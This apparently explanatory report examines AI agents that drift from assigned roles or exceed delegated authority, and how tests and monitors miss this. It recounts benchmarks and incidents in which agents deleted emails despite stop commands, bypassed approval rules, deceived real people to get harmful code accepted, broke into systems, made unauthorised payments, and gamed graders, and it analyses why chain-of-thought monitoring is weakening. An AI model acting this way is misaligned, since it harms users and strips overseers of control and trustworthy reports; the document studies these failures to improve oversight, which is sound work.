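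Maliha and colleagues tested this with 12 agents, based on models from at least five families, on office workflows with limited permissions. The agents completed 76.4% of the workflows, compared with 59.2% with role prompts alone and 66.8% with the best alternative, a fixed procedure that set the order in which agents communicated. An automated judge found that 93.5% of messages fitted their roles, compared with 78.2% with the fixed procedure. The average episode took 32.4 seconds instead of 28.5.

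Enforcing roles improved the results here, whereas it reduced accuracy in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. The likely reason is that nobody had trained these agents together on a reward they could increase by leaving their roles. Most of their breaches probably came from confusion about who should do what, so correcting them helped the team.

The method depends on good contracts, and Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtle breaches or suppress useful work that several roles legitimately share. When they tried to forbid all resemblance to other roles, the success rate fell to 69.8%. The judge that measured role consistency could also be biased. In the published algorithm, the system scores the rewritten message but releases it regardless of the score, so a failed rewrite could still reach the team.

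Checking messages also can't show how an agent produced them. A check might well catch a planner that writes "Pecos County" where its contract requires a number. It would probably miss a reader that answers from memory instead of from the passage, because the answer can look the same either way. The fixed output format that Yang and colleagues imposed on their planner had the same weakness. Altering the passage and seeing whether the answer changes is a better test of whether the reader is keeping to its role.

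### When better results are not enough

The owners of a quiz program that needs only correct answers about settled facts may reasonably accept role drift if it improves the answers. Customers usually don't care which part of a system produced a correct answer, and in tests by Yang and colleagues, teams without assigned roles did better than teams with them. But accuracy is rarely the only reason for dividing a system into roles, and a higher score doesn't make up for losing something else the owners depend on.

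The reader's role was meant to keep its answers based on current evidence. An ordinary test misses the loss of this role because the evidence still matches the model's memory, but the loss matters as soon as the facts change. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, an agent that answers from memory will still give the answer as 30. On the altered passages, which simulate such a change, the reader was right 87% of the time with Role Anchor and 59% without it.

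Auditability matters when somebody has to check the reasoning before acting on it. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends a suitable heart drug but cites a 38% reduction in cardiac events when the trial found 14%. A doctor who believes the figure may monitor the patient less closely.

Researchers trained a medical agent with 7 billion parameters to search for evidence and answer questions, at first rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that were uncited or unsupported by the cited source rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The agent's score for safe advice in medical consultations hardly changed. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points, so the agent had mostly been answering from memory.

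Division of labour matters when the owners want to save money, work in parallel or have one agent check another. A planner that finds the answers itself leaves the cheaper solver unused, and it can't have several solvers work on independent parts of the problem at once. The loss is more serious if the roles exist as a safeguard. Suppose one of the shop's agents calculates refunds and another recalculates them before approval. If the second agent starts copying the first one's figure, the shop no longer has an independent check, even if every refund so far has been correct.

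Keeping agents in their roles doesn't always reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues also trained a version that earned credit for a correct answer only if its cited sources supported every claim in its explanation. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, while accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than with the simpler reward. Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text now lowered accuracy by 17 points, which shows that the agent relied on it more. Both the problem and the remedy also appeared in a model with 14 billion parameters. On medical questions, the agent could do well legitimately by finding and using good evidence, while the planner depended on a solver that could do very little.

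Sometimes the assigned role is a bad one. If the planner is much better at answering questions than the solver, the owners could let it answer them and stop paying for the solver. They should make that change openly, under whatever rules they have for changing roles, and test the new arrangement as a single agent, so that nobody relies on a division of labour that no longer exists.

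## Acting beyond delegated authority

An agent can produce good results even when it has drifted from its role or acted without permission. If the shop's agent pays a customer a fair refund, the customer is satisfied and the shop pays no more than it would have anyway. The payment still exceeds the agent's authority, because the managers had left refund decisions to the staff.

### Why a harmless action can be unauthorised

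Delegating means giving someone a task while keeping the right to decide how far they may go. Zhang and colleagues, who described the agent that tidied an inbox when its user wanted only suggestions, take this idea from the law of agency. Under that law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The agent's most basic duty is to stay within the limits the principal set. If a client asks an estate agent for a list of offers and the agent accepts the best one, the agent breaks that duty, even if the client would have chosen the same offer.

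Most safety tests check for harm, so both the estate agent and the inbox agent would pass. Zhang and colleagues argue that unauthorised actions weaken the user's control and trust even when they do no damage. The user may also be held responsible for these actions, especially at work, where an email from an employee's agent looks like an email from the employee. A harmless case can also be a warning, since an agent that deletes promotional emails without permission may delete something important next time.

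This matters more as an agent grows. Let K be the set of actions an agent can take and A the set it is authorised to take. The unauthorised actions open to it are those in K but not in A. Growth adds actions to K. Some may already be in A, such as answering harder questions about orders, but A expands only when the people responsible decide to expand it. When the shop's agent discovered that its login worked with the payment service, K gained a class of payments, but A stayed the same.

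### Authorization contracts

Zhang and colleagues test whether agents respect such limits by writing a contract for each task. The table applies their format to a case in which one of the shop's customers has received a broken kettle.

| Part of the contract | What it records | The broken kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's request in ordinary language | "Please deal with this customer's complaint" |
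| Completion criteria | What counts as finishing the task | The customer gets a correct explanation of what happens next, and the staff get the refund request |
| Out-of-authorization actions | Specific actions that go beyond the request | Paying a refund; changing the order |

The agent sees only the instruction and has to infer the limits from that and its surroundings. A judge then checks the whole run separately against the other two parts, the completion criteria and the list of unauthorized actions. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion, and it exceeds the agent's authority if it includes at least one listed action. The shop's agent does both if it explains the returns process correctly and also pays the refund. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. While finding the right fix, the agent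 posts some of the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

The contract's main weakness is that its authors have to think of the forbidden actions in advance. If the shop's managers wrote it before the agent gained access to the payment service, they might not have forbidden payments, because the agent couldn't yet make them. The contract also wouldn't reveal that the agent's suggested figures had begun to determine refunds, unless the managers had thought to forbid suggestions.

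### A benchmark of 286 tasks

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded a user's instructions. They turned each case into a task and produced 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance, healthcare and software. They run on simulated services where nothing technically prevents the forbidden action, because the test concerns permission rather than ability. Every task has a permitted way to finish. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses requests for anything the task doesn't permit.

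The researchers tested four models, each with low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks that supplied the agent's workflow, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 configurations. Agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both with high reasoning effort in the same framework. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs. A person who checked 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it in 97 about whether the agent's actions were authorized.

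Agents overstepped their authority about as often when they completed the task (19.1% of runs) as when they didn't (19.7%). In one unfinished run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, and Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file before running out of steps. Completion rates and overstepping were also uncorrelated across the 24 configurations. This is only a weak test of whether more capable agents overstep more, because most configurations had similar completion rates, between 93% and 97%. But it does show that a high completion rate is no reason to expect an agent to stay within its authority.

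More reasoning didn't help on average, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant, so a developer would have to test the effect on the particular model.

The prospect of harm also made little difference. In 91 pairs of tasks, the forbidden action caused direct harm, such as a loss of money or private data, in one version but not the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with the harmful version and 20.8% with the harmless one, a difference that could be due to chance.

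### Ordinary pressure and questions to the user

Each task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. Some of it is malicious, such as a forged approval or a planted message telling the agent to take the forbidden action. Most of it is ordinary. The instruction may be vague, an old instruction may still seem to apply, or the permitted procedure may take more steps than a shortcut. In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure.

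One possible reason for the gap is that developers train models to distrust planted instructions, and a tempting shortcut contains none. The size of the gap also depends on how tempting the researchers made each situation. Even so, a company that tests its agents only against attackers could miss failures that arise under ordinary pressure. The shop's agent would face such pressure every day, from customers who want their money quickly and staff who are slow to reply.

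In 31.8% of runs, agents asked the simulated user a question before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. Gemini 3.8 Flash seldom asked, but when it did, it overstepped in only 3 of 143 runs.

This is a correlation, so asking may not be what kept agents within their limits. Agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to notice. In 214 of the 313 runs where agents both asked a question and overstepped, they asked only after their first unauthorised action, too late for the answer to prevent it. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy person who gets ten questions a day may start approving proposals without reading them.

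### Why one in five is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues arrived at the 19.2% by starting from known failures and putting pressure on the agent in every task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) treats the figure as a general failure rate for delegated work. Zhang and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. Their method doesn't support it, because a great many everyday requests involve no such pressure. They also left out the access controls that would stop some of these actions in a real company.

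Other features of the benchmark could make the figure too low. The judge checked only for actions on the contract's list, so it missed any other unauthorised action. Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 steps, which is too short for problems that build up over days. The benchmark also tested agents as supplied, so it does not measure overstepping by agents that have outgrown a specification through months of work.

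The benchmark is more useful for comparing agents and finding particular weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of the 720 combinations of agent and task, the agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs. If every run had carried an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. The same agents therefore seem to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. That is encouraging for developers, because recurring failures are easier to find and fix than random ones.

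### Coding agents that do too much

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower version of the problem in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They call an action overeager if the user hasn't authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive information. In their main example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding products in the example destroyed the password file, although the result could still count as a tidy folder.

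The full benchmark has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. While building it, Qu and colleagues noticed that stating the permitted scope in the prompt made the test much easier. Across 76 scenarios, removing that passage raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Stating the limits in the prompt seems an easy precaution, but its effect may be much smaller in general than in those 76 scenarios, which the researchers had chosen by hand. When they varied several other features of the tasks at the same time, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A written limit also helps only if its author foresaw the action and the agent still has the text when it acts.

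The software around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that tends to ask before continuing. Across three models, the rates were 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and 5.4% to 27.7% in three more permissive products. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than those in the other products, so they weren't simply doing less, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

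Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands and found almost no advantage. Its rate was 18.1%, compared with 19.7% and 19.6% for the other two frameworks. They gave all three frameworks the same business tools and simulated user, which may have removed much of what made OpenHands cautious in the other study. If so, a company can't rely on a framework's name and has to check how its own copy handles permission.

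In a sample of 50 runs that a person also labelled, the automatic judge in the study by Qu and colleagues caught every overeager run, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all of one type. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), searched for scenarios that would provoke overeager behaviour and found it in 19.51% of tasks over 10,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rate, 19.2%, but this is a coincidence, since each rate depends on how the researchers chose their tasks.

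### Complaints and recorded incidents

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at failures outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and related tools. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work in a way the user hadn't expected, and the researchers sorted these into 23 categories. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases, which rely mainly on media reports. It used 12 categories, and an incident could fall into several. The table lists the categories closest to exceeding authority or leaving a role.

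| Study | Category | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | Unsanctioned scope expansion | 498 | Work outside the requested task |
| Mittal and colleagues | Under-escalation | 276 | Consequential actions without asking first |
| Mittal and colleagues | Role boundary violation | 52 | Work outside the agent's intended role |
| Mittal and colleagues | Unsanctioned delegation | 42 | Needless sub-agents, or sub-agents with too much access |
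| Wang and colleagues | Boundary violation | 261 | Going further than the user asked in the current task |
| Wang and colleagues | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | Moving away from the intended role or the user's wishes over time |
| Wang and colleagues | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | Permission for one purpose spreading to others |

Scope expansion makes up 7.5% of the failures on Reddit, role boundary violation 0.8% and unsanctioned delegation 0.6%. One user wanted an agent to advise on changes to a document, but it began rewriting sections itself. This is close to role-taking, because the agent took on the writer's work as well as its own. An agent can also exceed its authority through sub-agents, which it starts to do part of its work. If the shop's agent may read orders but not change them, it has no authority to let a sub-agent change them either.

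These counts don't measure how common the failures are, because people post about what annoys or surprises them, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. When Mittal and colleagues described the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had encountered, the resulting ranking barely correlated with the one from Reddit. The participants also thought that the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so users may never report some of the worst ones. An agent that asked permission for everything would rarely overstep, but few people would want to use it. Reddit users also complained about agents that asked for permission unnecessarily, in 81 descriptions.

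The incident databases are instead biased towards cases that make the news. Wang and colleagues also use a broad definition of an agent. They classed 170 of the 261 boundary violations as low-autonomy, meaning that a person took part at every step. In one, an image tool lightened a student's skin when asked for a more professional portrait. The 91 high-autonomy cases involve systems closer to the agents discussed here. In one of them, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

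Overextension of authority was the rarest of Wang and colleagues' three categories, but it fits agents that change after approval particularly well. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was given a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated access. Two people normally had to approve changes to the live system, but the inherited access alone let Kiro bypass that rule and take actions that nobody had decided to permit. It deleted and recreated part of the system, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

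### The instruction that an inbox agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she said she had told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Screenshots show her telling it to stop three times in about three minutes while it continued to issue commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

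Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same procedure had worked for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. Yue attributes the difference to the size of her real inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software compresses the earlier part, a process called compaction. Yue believes her instruction to wait was lost in this process.

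The explanation is plausible but incomplete. SmarterArticles reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, and a model can give a convincing account of its past behaviour without access to the real cause. More importantly, she sent the stop messages after the deletions had begun, so the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain why the messages had no effect. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and Wang and colleagues report that it irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt.

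On Yue's account, neither the model nor its tools had changed since the trial, so this wasn't capability growth. The agent had always been able to delete messages, and the only restriction on doing so was a sentence in its context, which was lost during compaction. The trial couldn't have revealed this problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. An agent that collects memories and takes on longer tasks will fill its context more often, which puts any limits that exist only as text at greater risk of being lost.

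### Unsanctioned actions in a security evaluation

A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used deception to try to get it approved. A human reviewer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

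AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them broke out of its test environment. AISI had also switched off some of the makers' safety filters to measure what the models could do at full strength. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, uses the case to distinguish a failure of containment, in which an agent defeats the controls around it, from a failure of authority, in which it misuses access it already has. A stronger sandbox helps with failures of containment, but it does not stop an agent from misusing access that its owners have deliberately left open.

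The share of runs, about 8%, can't be used to estimate how often agents would overstep in ordinary use. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, most of them as part of one sustained effort, and later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also overstepped when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than part of a fictional test.

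The agents exceeded their authority even though AISI never told them not to use the internet in this way. Permission to download tools doesn't imply permission to deceive strangers, just as permission to read orders doesn't imply permission to pay refunds. The missing instruction still matters because it shows how a specification becomes outdated. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Newer models could do far more with the same access. An authorization contract for the earlier models would probably have omitted these actions, since AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people.

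## What growth does to testing and monitoring

Safety tests can go out of date, just as AISI's judgement about internet access did. A test result is evidence about one version of an agent in one role, and it becomes weaker as the agent or its role changes. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Growth complicates all three, because the audit describes an older agent, the monitor uses an outdated baseline for normal behaviour, and investigators have to work out which version acted.

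### How a test goes stale

Suppose the shop's agent answered its five hundred test questions without a serious mistake. Six months later that result is still real, but it describes the agent as it was then, with an empty memory, two tools and no influence over refunds.

If the managers repeat the test, they will learn whether the agent still answers those questions correctly, but not whether its refund figures are fair, because the test was written before the agent had that job. Rerunning the old test may be enough after a change of version, but a change of role requires a new test.

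Some changes hardly affect a test's relevance, but the managers can't safely identify them from the agent's notes alone. A note about delays at a regional depot seems unlikely to change how the agent responds when someone asks for another customer's address. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that memories of harmless tasks made agents comply with harmful requests more often.

### A million possible tool sets

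The managers may not be able to test every form the agent could take before they approve it. If the agent can end up with any combination of 20 optional tools, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets. Checking each set for one minute, one after another, would take about two years, and putting the five hundred questions to the agent with each set would take more than 524 million runs. A 21st tool, perhaps one that the agent wrote itself, would double these figures. The calculation also leaves out differences in memory, workflow and model.

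A single test with all 20 tools available can miss failures that occur only when a tool is missing. For example, an agent that would archive messages if it had a tool for that may delete them if it doesn't. Testing every pair of tools takes only 190 tests. It could reveal the danger of combining a tool that reads customers' addresses with one that posts to a public website, but it would miss any failure that requires three tools.

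In practice the agent has only one set of tools at a time. If it gains one tool a month, the managers have one new set to test each month, which is manageable. The million possible combinations are a reason not to rely on a single approval to cover whatever tools the agent may later acquire.

### Three blind spots

Monitoring can cover the time between tests because it tracks the agent's behaviour in use. It compares that behaviour with a standard, and growth can make the standard misleading.

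The simplest way to judge an agent is by the quality of its final result, but that can stay high while the agent's role changes. The planner that Cao and colleagues trained became more accurate as it took over the solver's job, so its owners would have needed a separate test of its role. A final score can also hide how an agent got its answer. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that bypassed a government website's access controls during a research task and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. The model that graded its answers marked some correct and others incorrect, but didn't consistently flag how the agent had obtained them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes on a different incident, argues that such a grader does further harm during training, because a model rewarded for undetected cheating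 becomes more likely to cheat again.

Monitors also commonly compare an agent with its own recent behaviour. If this baseline updates as the agent changes, the monitor can miss a slow change completely. Suppose the shop's monitor compares each week's average refund with the average for the previous four weeks and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 10%. If refunds grow by 2% a week, each new figure is only about 5% above the recent average, so the alarm never goes off. After a year the average refund is 2.8 times its original size.

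A fixed baseline from the week of approval would trigger an alarm in the fifth week. It would also trigger alarms for legitimate changes, such as higher prices or a Christmas rush, and managers would have to check each alarm. The shop could reasonably keep both baselines, using the moving one to detect sudden faults and the fixed one to detect slow change. Staff who review refunds by hand can also miss slow change if they compare each figure with those they approved last month.

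A monitor may also compare an agent's behaviour with what is normal for a particular role. Suppose the shop's monitor was trained on months of answered questions and treats any payment as suspicious. If the managers then authorise the agent to pay small refunds, the monitor will flag every one. With 200 refunds a day, of which two are wrong, 99% of the alarms are false, and staff will probably stop reading them. If the managers retune the monitor to accept payments, it will miss unauthorised payments by another agent that is still only supposed to answer questions.

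The monitor therefore has to know the agent's current role. That is difficult in teams like Dochkina's, where agents chose a new role for almost every task. The monitor can't rely on the agent's own description of its role alone, because an agent that had wrongly taken over refunds would then look normal.

### How many prompts a test needs

A test can also miss a failure simply because it is too small. If an agent fails on a proportion p of prompts, and each prompt is an independent trial, then the chance of seeing at least one failure in n prompts is

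1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need n prompts, where n is at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p) and p is the agent's failure rate per prompt. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested completed 20.6% of malicious-code requests with its memory and 0.6% without it. With memory, testers need 13 prompts, since the chance that the agent completes none of them is 0.794^13, or just under 5%. Without memory, they need 498.

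A test of 13 prompts would therefore detect this particular change quite well, showing at least one failure 95% of the time with the memory and only about 7.5% of the time without it. But passing all 13 prompts is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because an agent that fails on one prompt in ten would still pass about a quarter of the time. The shop's five hundred questions without a serious mistake were stronger evidence, making a failure rate above 0.6% unlikely, though only on questions of that kind.

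Small increases are much harder to detect. If the failure rate doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, testers would need to run about 3,900 prompts on each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The increase could still matter to a busy company, because an agent that handled 500 such cases a day would go from three daily failures to six.

These calculations depend on the prompts being independent, and test prompts often aren't. An agent may pass or fail all 13 versions of the same request. Zhang and colleagues found that agents tended to exceed their authority repeatedly on the same tasks, so running one task 13 times is a poor substitute for running 13 different tasks. The prompts must also resemble the situations in which the agent fails, since questions about late parcels won't reveal that it overpays refunds, however many are asked.

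### Scheduled tests and tests after a change

The timing of a test matters most when behaviour changes suddenly. In the customer-service simulation that Shao and colleagues ran, the agent's safety collapsed after about round 60. Suppose the collapse began in round 61, and that the first test after a collapse always detects it. Testing every 10 rounds would detect the collapse at round 70, after 10 unsafe rounds, while testing every 50 rounds would detect it at round 100, after 40. If a collapse is equally likely to begin in any round, the agent would be unsafe for an average of 5.5 rounds before detection with the shorter interval and 25.5 with the longer one.

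More frequent tests don't have to use more prompts. Testers with 65 prompts for every 50 rounds could use them all at once or run five tests of 13. If the failure rate jumps to 20.6%, the first small test will probably find the problem. If the agent fails steadily on 2% of prompts, one small test has a 23% chance of showing a failure, but the five together have a 73% chance, the same as the large test. Splitting the prompts therefore loses little, provided the testers combine the results and each test takes little work to set up.

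The shop could instead test the agent whenever one of its parts changes. It can do this before customers use the new version, as in MOSS, the system that tries each repair on isolated copies. The managers still have to decide whether the change needs fresh approval, but they can decide before it causes any harm. This works well for new tools, workflows and models, because the shop can identify when each change happens.

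Memory is harder to test because it may change after every conversation, and a full test for each new note would be impractical. The shop could test after every hundred notes, but in the simulation a single well-rated refund seems to have started the problem. Testing after any new note about money might have caught it sooner.

Tests run after a change can also miss a fault that appears much later, such as one caused by a hidden assumption in a tool or an instruction lost during compaction. The model's maker may update it without telling the shop. Scheduled tests have a chance of finding these problems because they don't depend on somebody noticing a change, so the shop needs them as well as tests after changes.

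### Incidents that companies found months later

A record of an agent's actions is useful only if someone examines it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of incident, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form, falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched the description.

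The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts or make purchases, among other things, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

Nothing suggests that this model had changed, so the case is evidence of slow detection, not of growth. The same delay would cause more trouble with an agent that rewrites itself. Hope, the agent that Razzhigaev and colleagues studied, changed its code 1,085 times in 161 days. At that rate, it would change about 485 times in the same 72 days, and the version responsible for an incident would be replaced long before anyone noticed the incident.

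A company that searches its old records can still miss incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had broken out of a test environment. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found its three incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. The batch contained a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system.

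In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a test. In late September, OpenAI teams were still going through internal logs and finding previously unknown cases, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. One person familiar with the work put the total at roughly two dozen by mid-September, and OpenAI expected the review to take "months". By early October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which also quotes Reuters.

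By 16 October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents. Forlini reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made an unauthorised payment from it on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September.

In at least some of these cases, the models' written reasoning contained clear warning signs. The model that took the hospital data repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical, and the one that used the wallet asked whether it had permission. A monitor that read those passages at the time could have stopped both. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for such behaviour to all traffic from reinforcement learning and evaluations.

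Detection may already be faster as a result. In the most recent incident on the list, on 6 October, a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, and OpenAI disclosed it within ten days. But this is a single case, and recent incidents on such a list will always seem to have been found quickly, because those that take months to find are not on it yet.

### Visible reasoning reveals less in newer models

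The doubts about the hospital data and the wallet appeared in the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. Many monitors are language models that read this text along with the agent's actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

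In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their text reveals less about how they reached a decision. AISI also found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) draw on pre-release tests of frontier models and note that some of the decline has been faster than they expected.

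OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links part of the trend to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure success at this stage by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the figure. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without written reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a better-trained network can do more of the work internally before it produces any text. Some changes to a model's architecture also let it solve more problems without written reasoning.

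The study also measured how well models can control the content of their reasoning when asked to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had found that frontier models were poor at this and treated the result as reassuring. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can strengthen this ability.

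Neither measure shows directly that a monitor will fail, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. The link with pretraining is still a concern because the usual way of improving models, lowering perplexity, also tends to weaken this kind of monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the correlation and asks all frontier developers to publish their own figures. Those figures would help show whether the correlation holds outside OpenAI, although newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides perplexity.

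These findings compare different models, not one agent before and after months of work. They apply most directly when a maker replaces the model inside an agent. If the shop's agent gets a stronger model, it may answer better while the unchanged monitor sees less of how the agent decides. The findings may also apply to agents that retrain themselves, since these often use reinforcement learning on material that a model produced. But nobody has shown that such an agent's reasoning becomes less informative as it improves.

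The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has no monitor's verdict to optimise against. They tried the method on three test models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, and monitoring improved for all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded in this way. These results are promising evidence that developers can deliberately improve monitorability, but they don't yet show that the method would keep working on successive generations of frontier models. A company that only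 rents its model would also depend on the model's maker to apply the method.

### Change logs and tests of single components

Other improvements in monitoring, such as change logs, don't depend on written reasoning. A change log records what changed in an agent, when, and who or what changed it. Hope provides the best example of a change log in long use, with records that distinguish the agent's own code changes from those that people made.

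A log shows that an agent changed, but not whether its behaviour got worse. It is most useful for changes to code, which people can read, and much less useful for a retrained model or several thousand memories.

Component-level probes help with this by testing the effect of one part at a time. Suppose the shop's agent has started to overpay. The managers can run it with its present model, tools and workflow, but with the empty memory it had when it was approved. If the overpayment stops, the memory is at least part of the cause. Zhao and colleagues used a similar method to show that the content of stored memories made agents less safe.

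The part has to be tested inside the complete agent, because its effect can depend on the other parts. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, a newer model helped the evolved agent but not the original one. Swapping each of the four parts separately takes four tests, but finding a problem that appears only with a particular combination could take up to 16, one for every mixture of old and new parts. That is far fewer than the million tool sets, because the search covers only the changes recorded in the log.

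### Finding where a run went wrong

Drift diagnosis tries to find where an agent's behaviour departed from its task. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this within a single run. An agent can usually complete a task correctly in several ways, so the method compares its actions with a set of acceptable runs. Drift begins at the first step from which the agent no longer follows any of them.

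In practice nobody has a complete list of acceptable runs, so a small language model judges the steps. It starts from a step that a separate detector marked as suspicious and works backwards. If a step doesn't fit the task, the model lists the changes the agent made there, checks the documentation of the software involved, and decides which changes can be undone. The search ends after several acceptable steps in a row, because one alone could be a coincidence.

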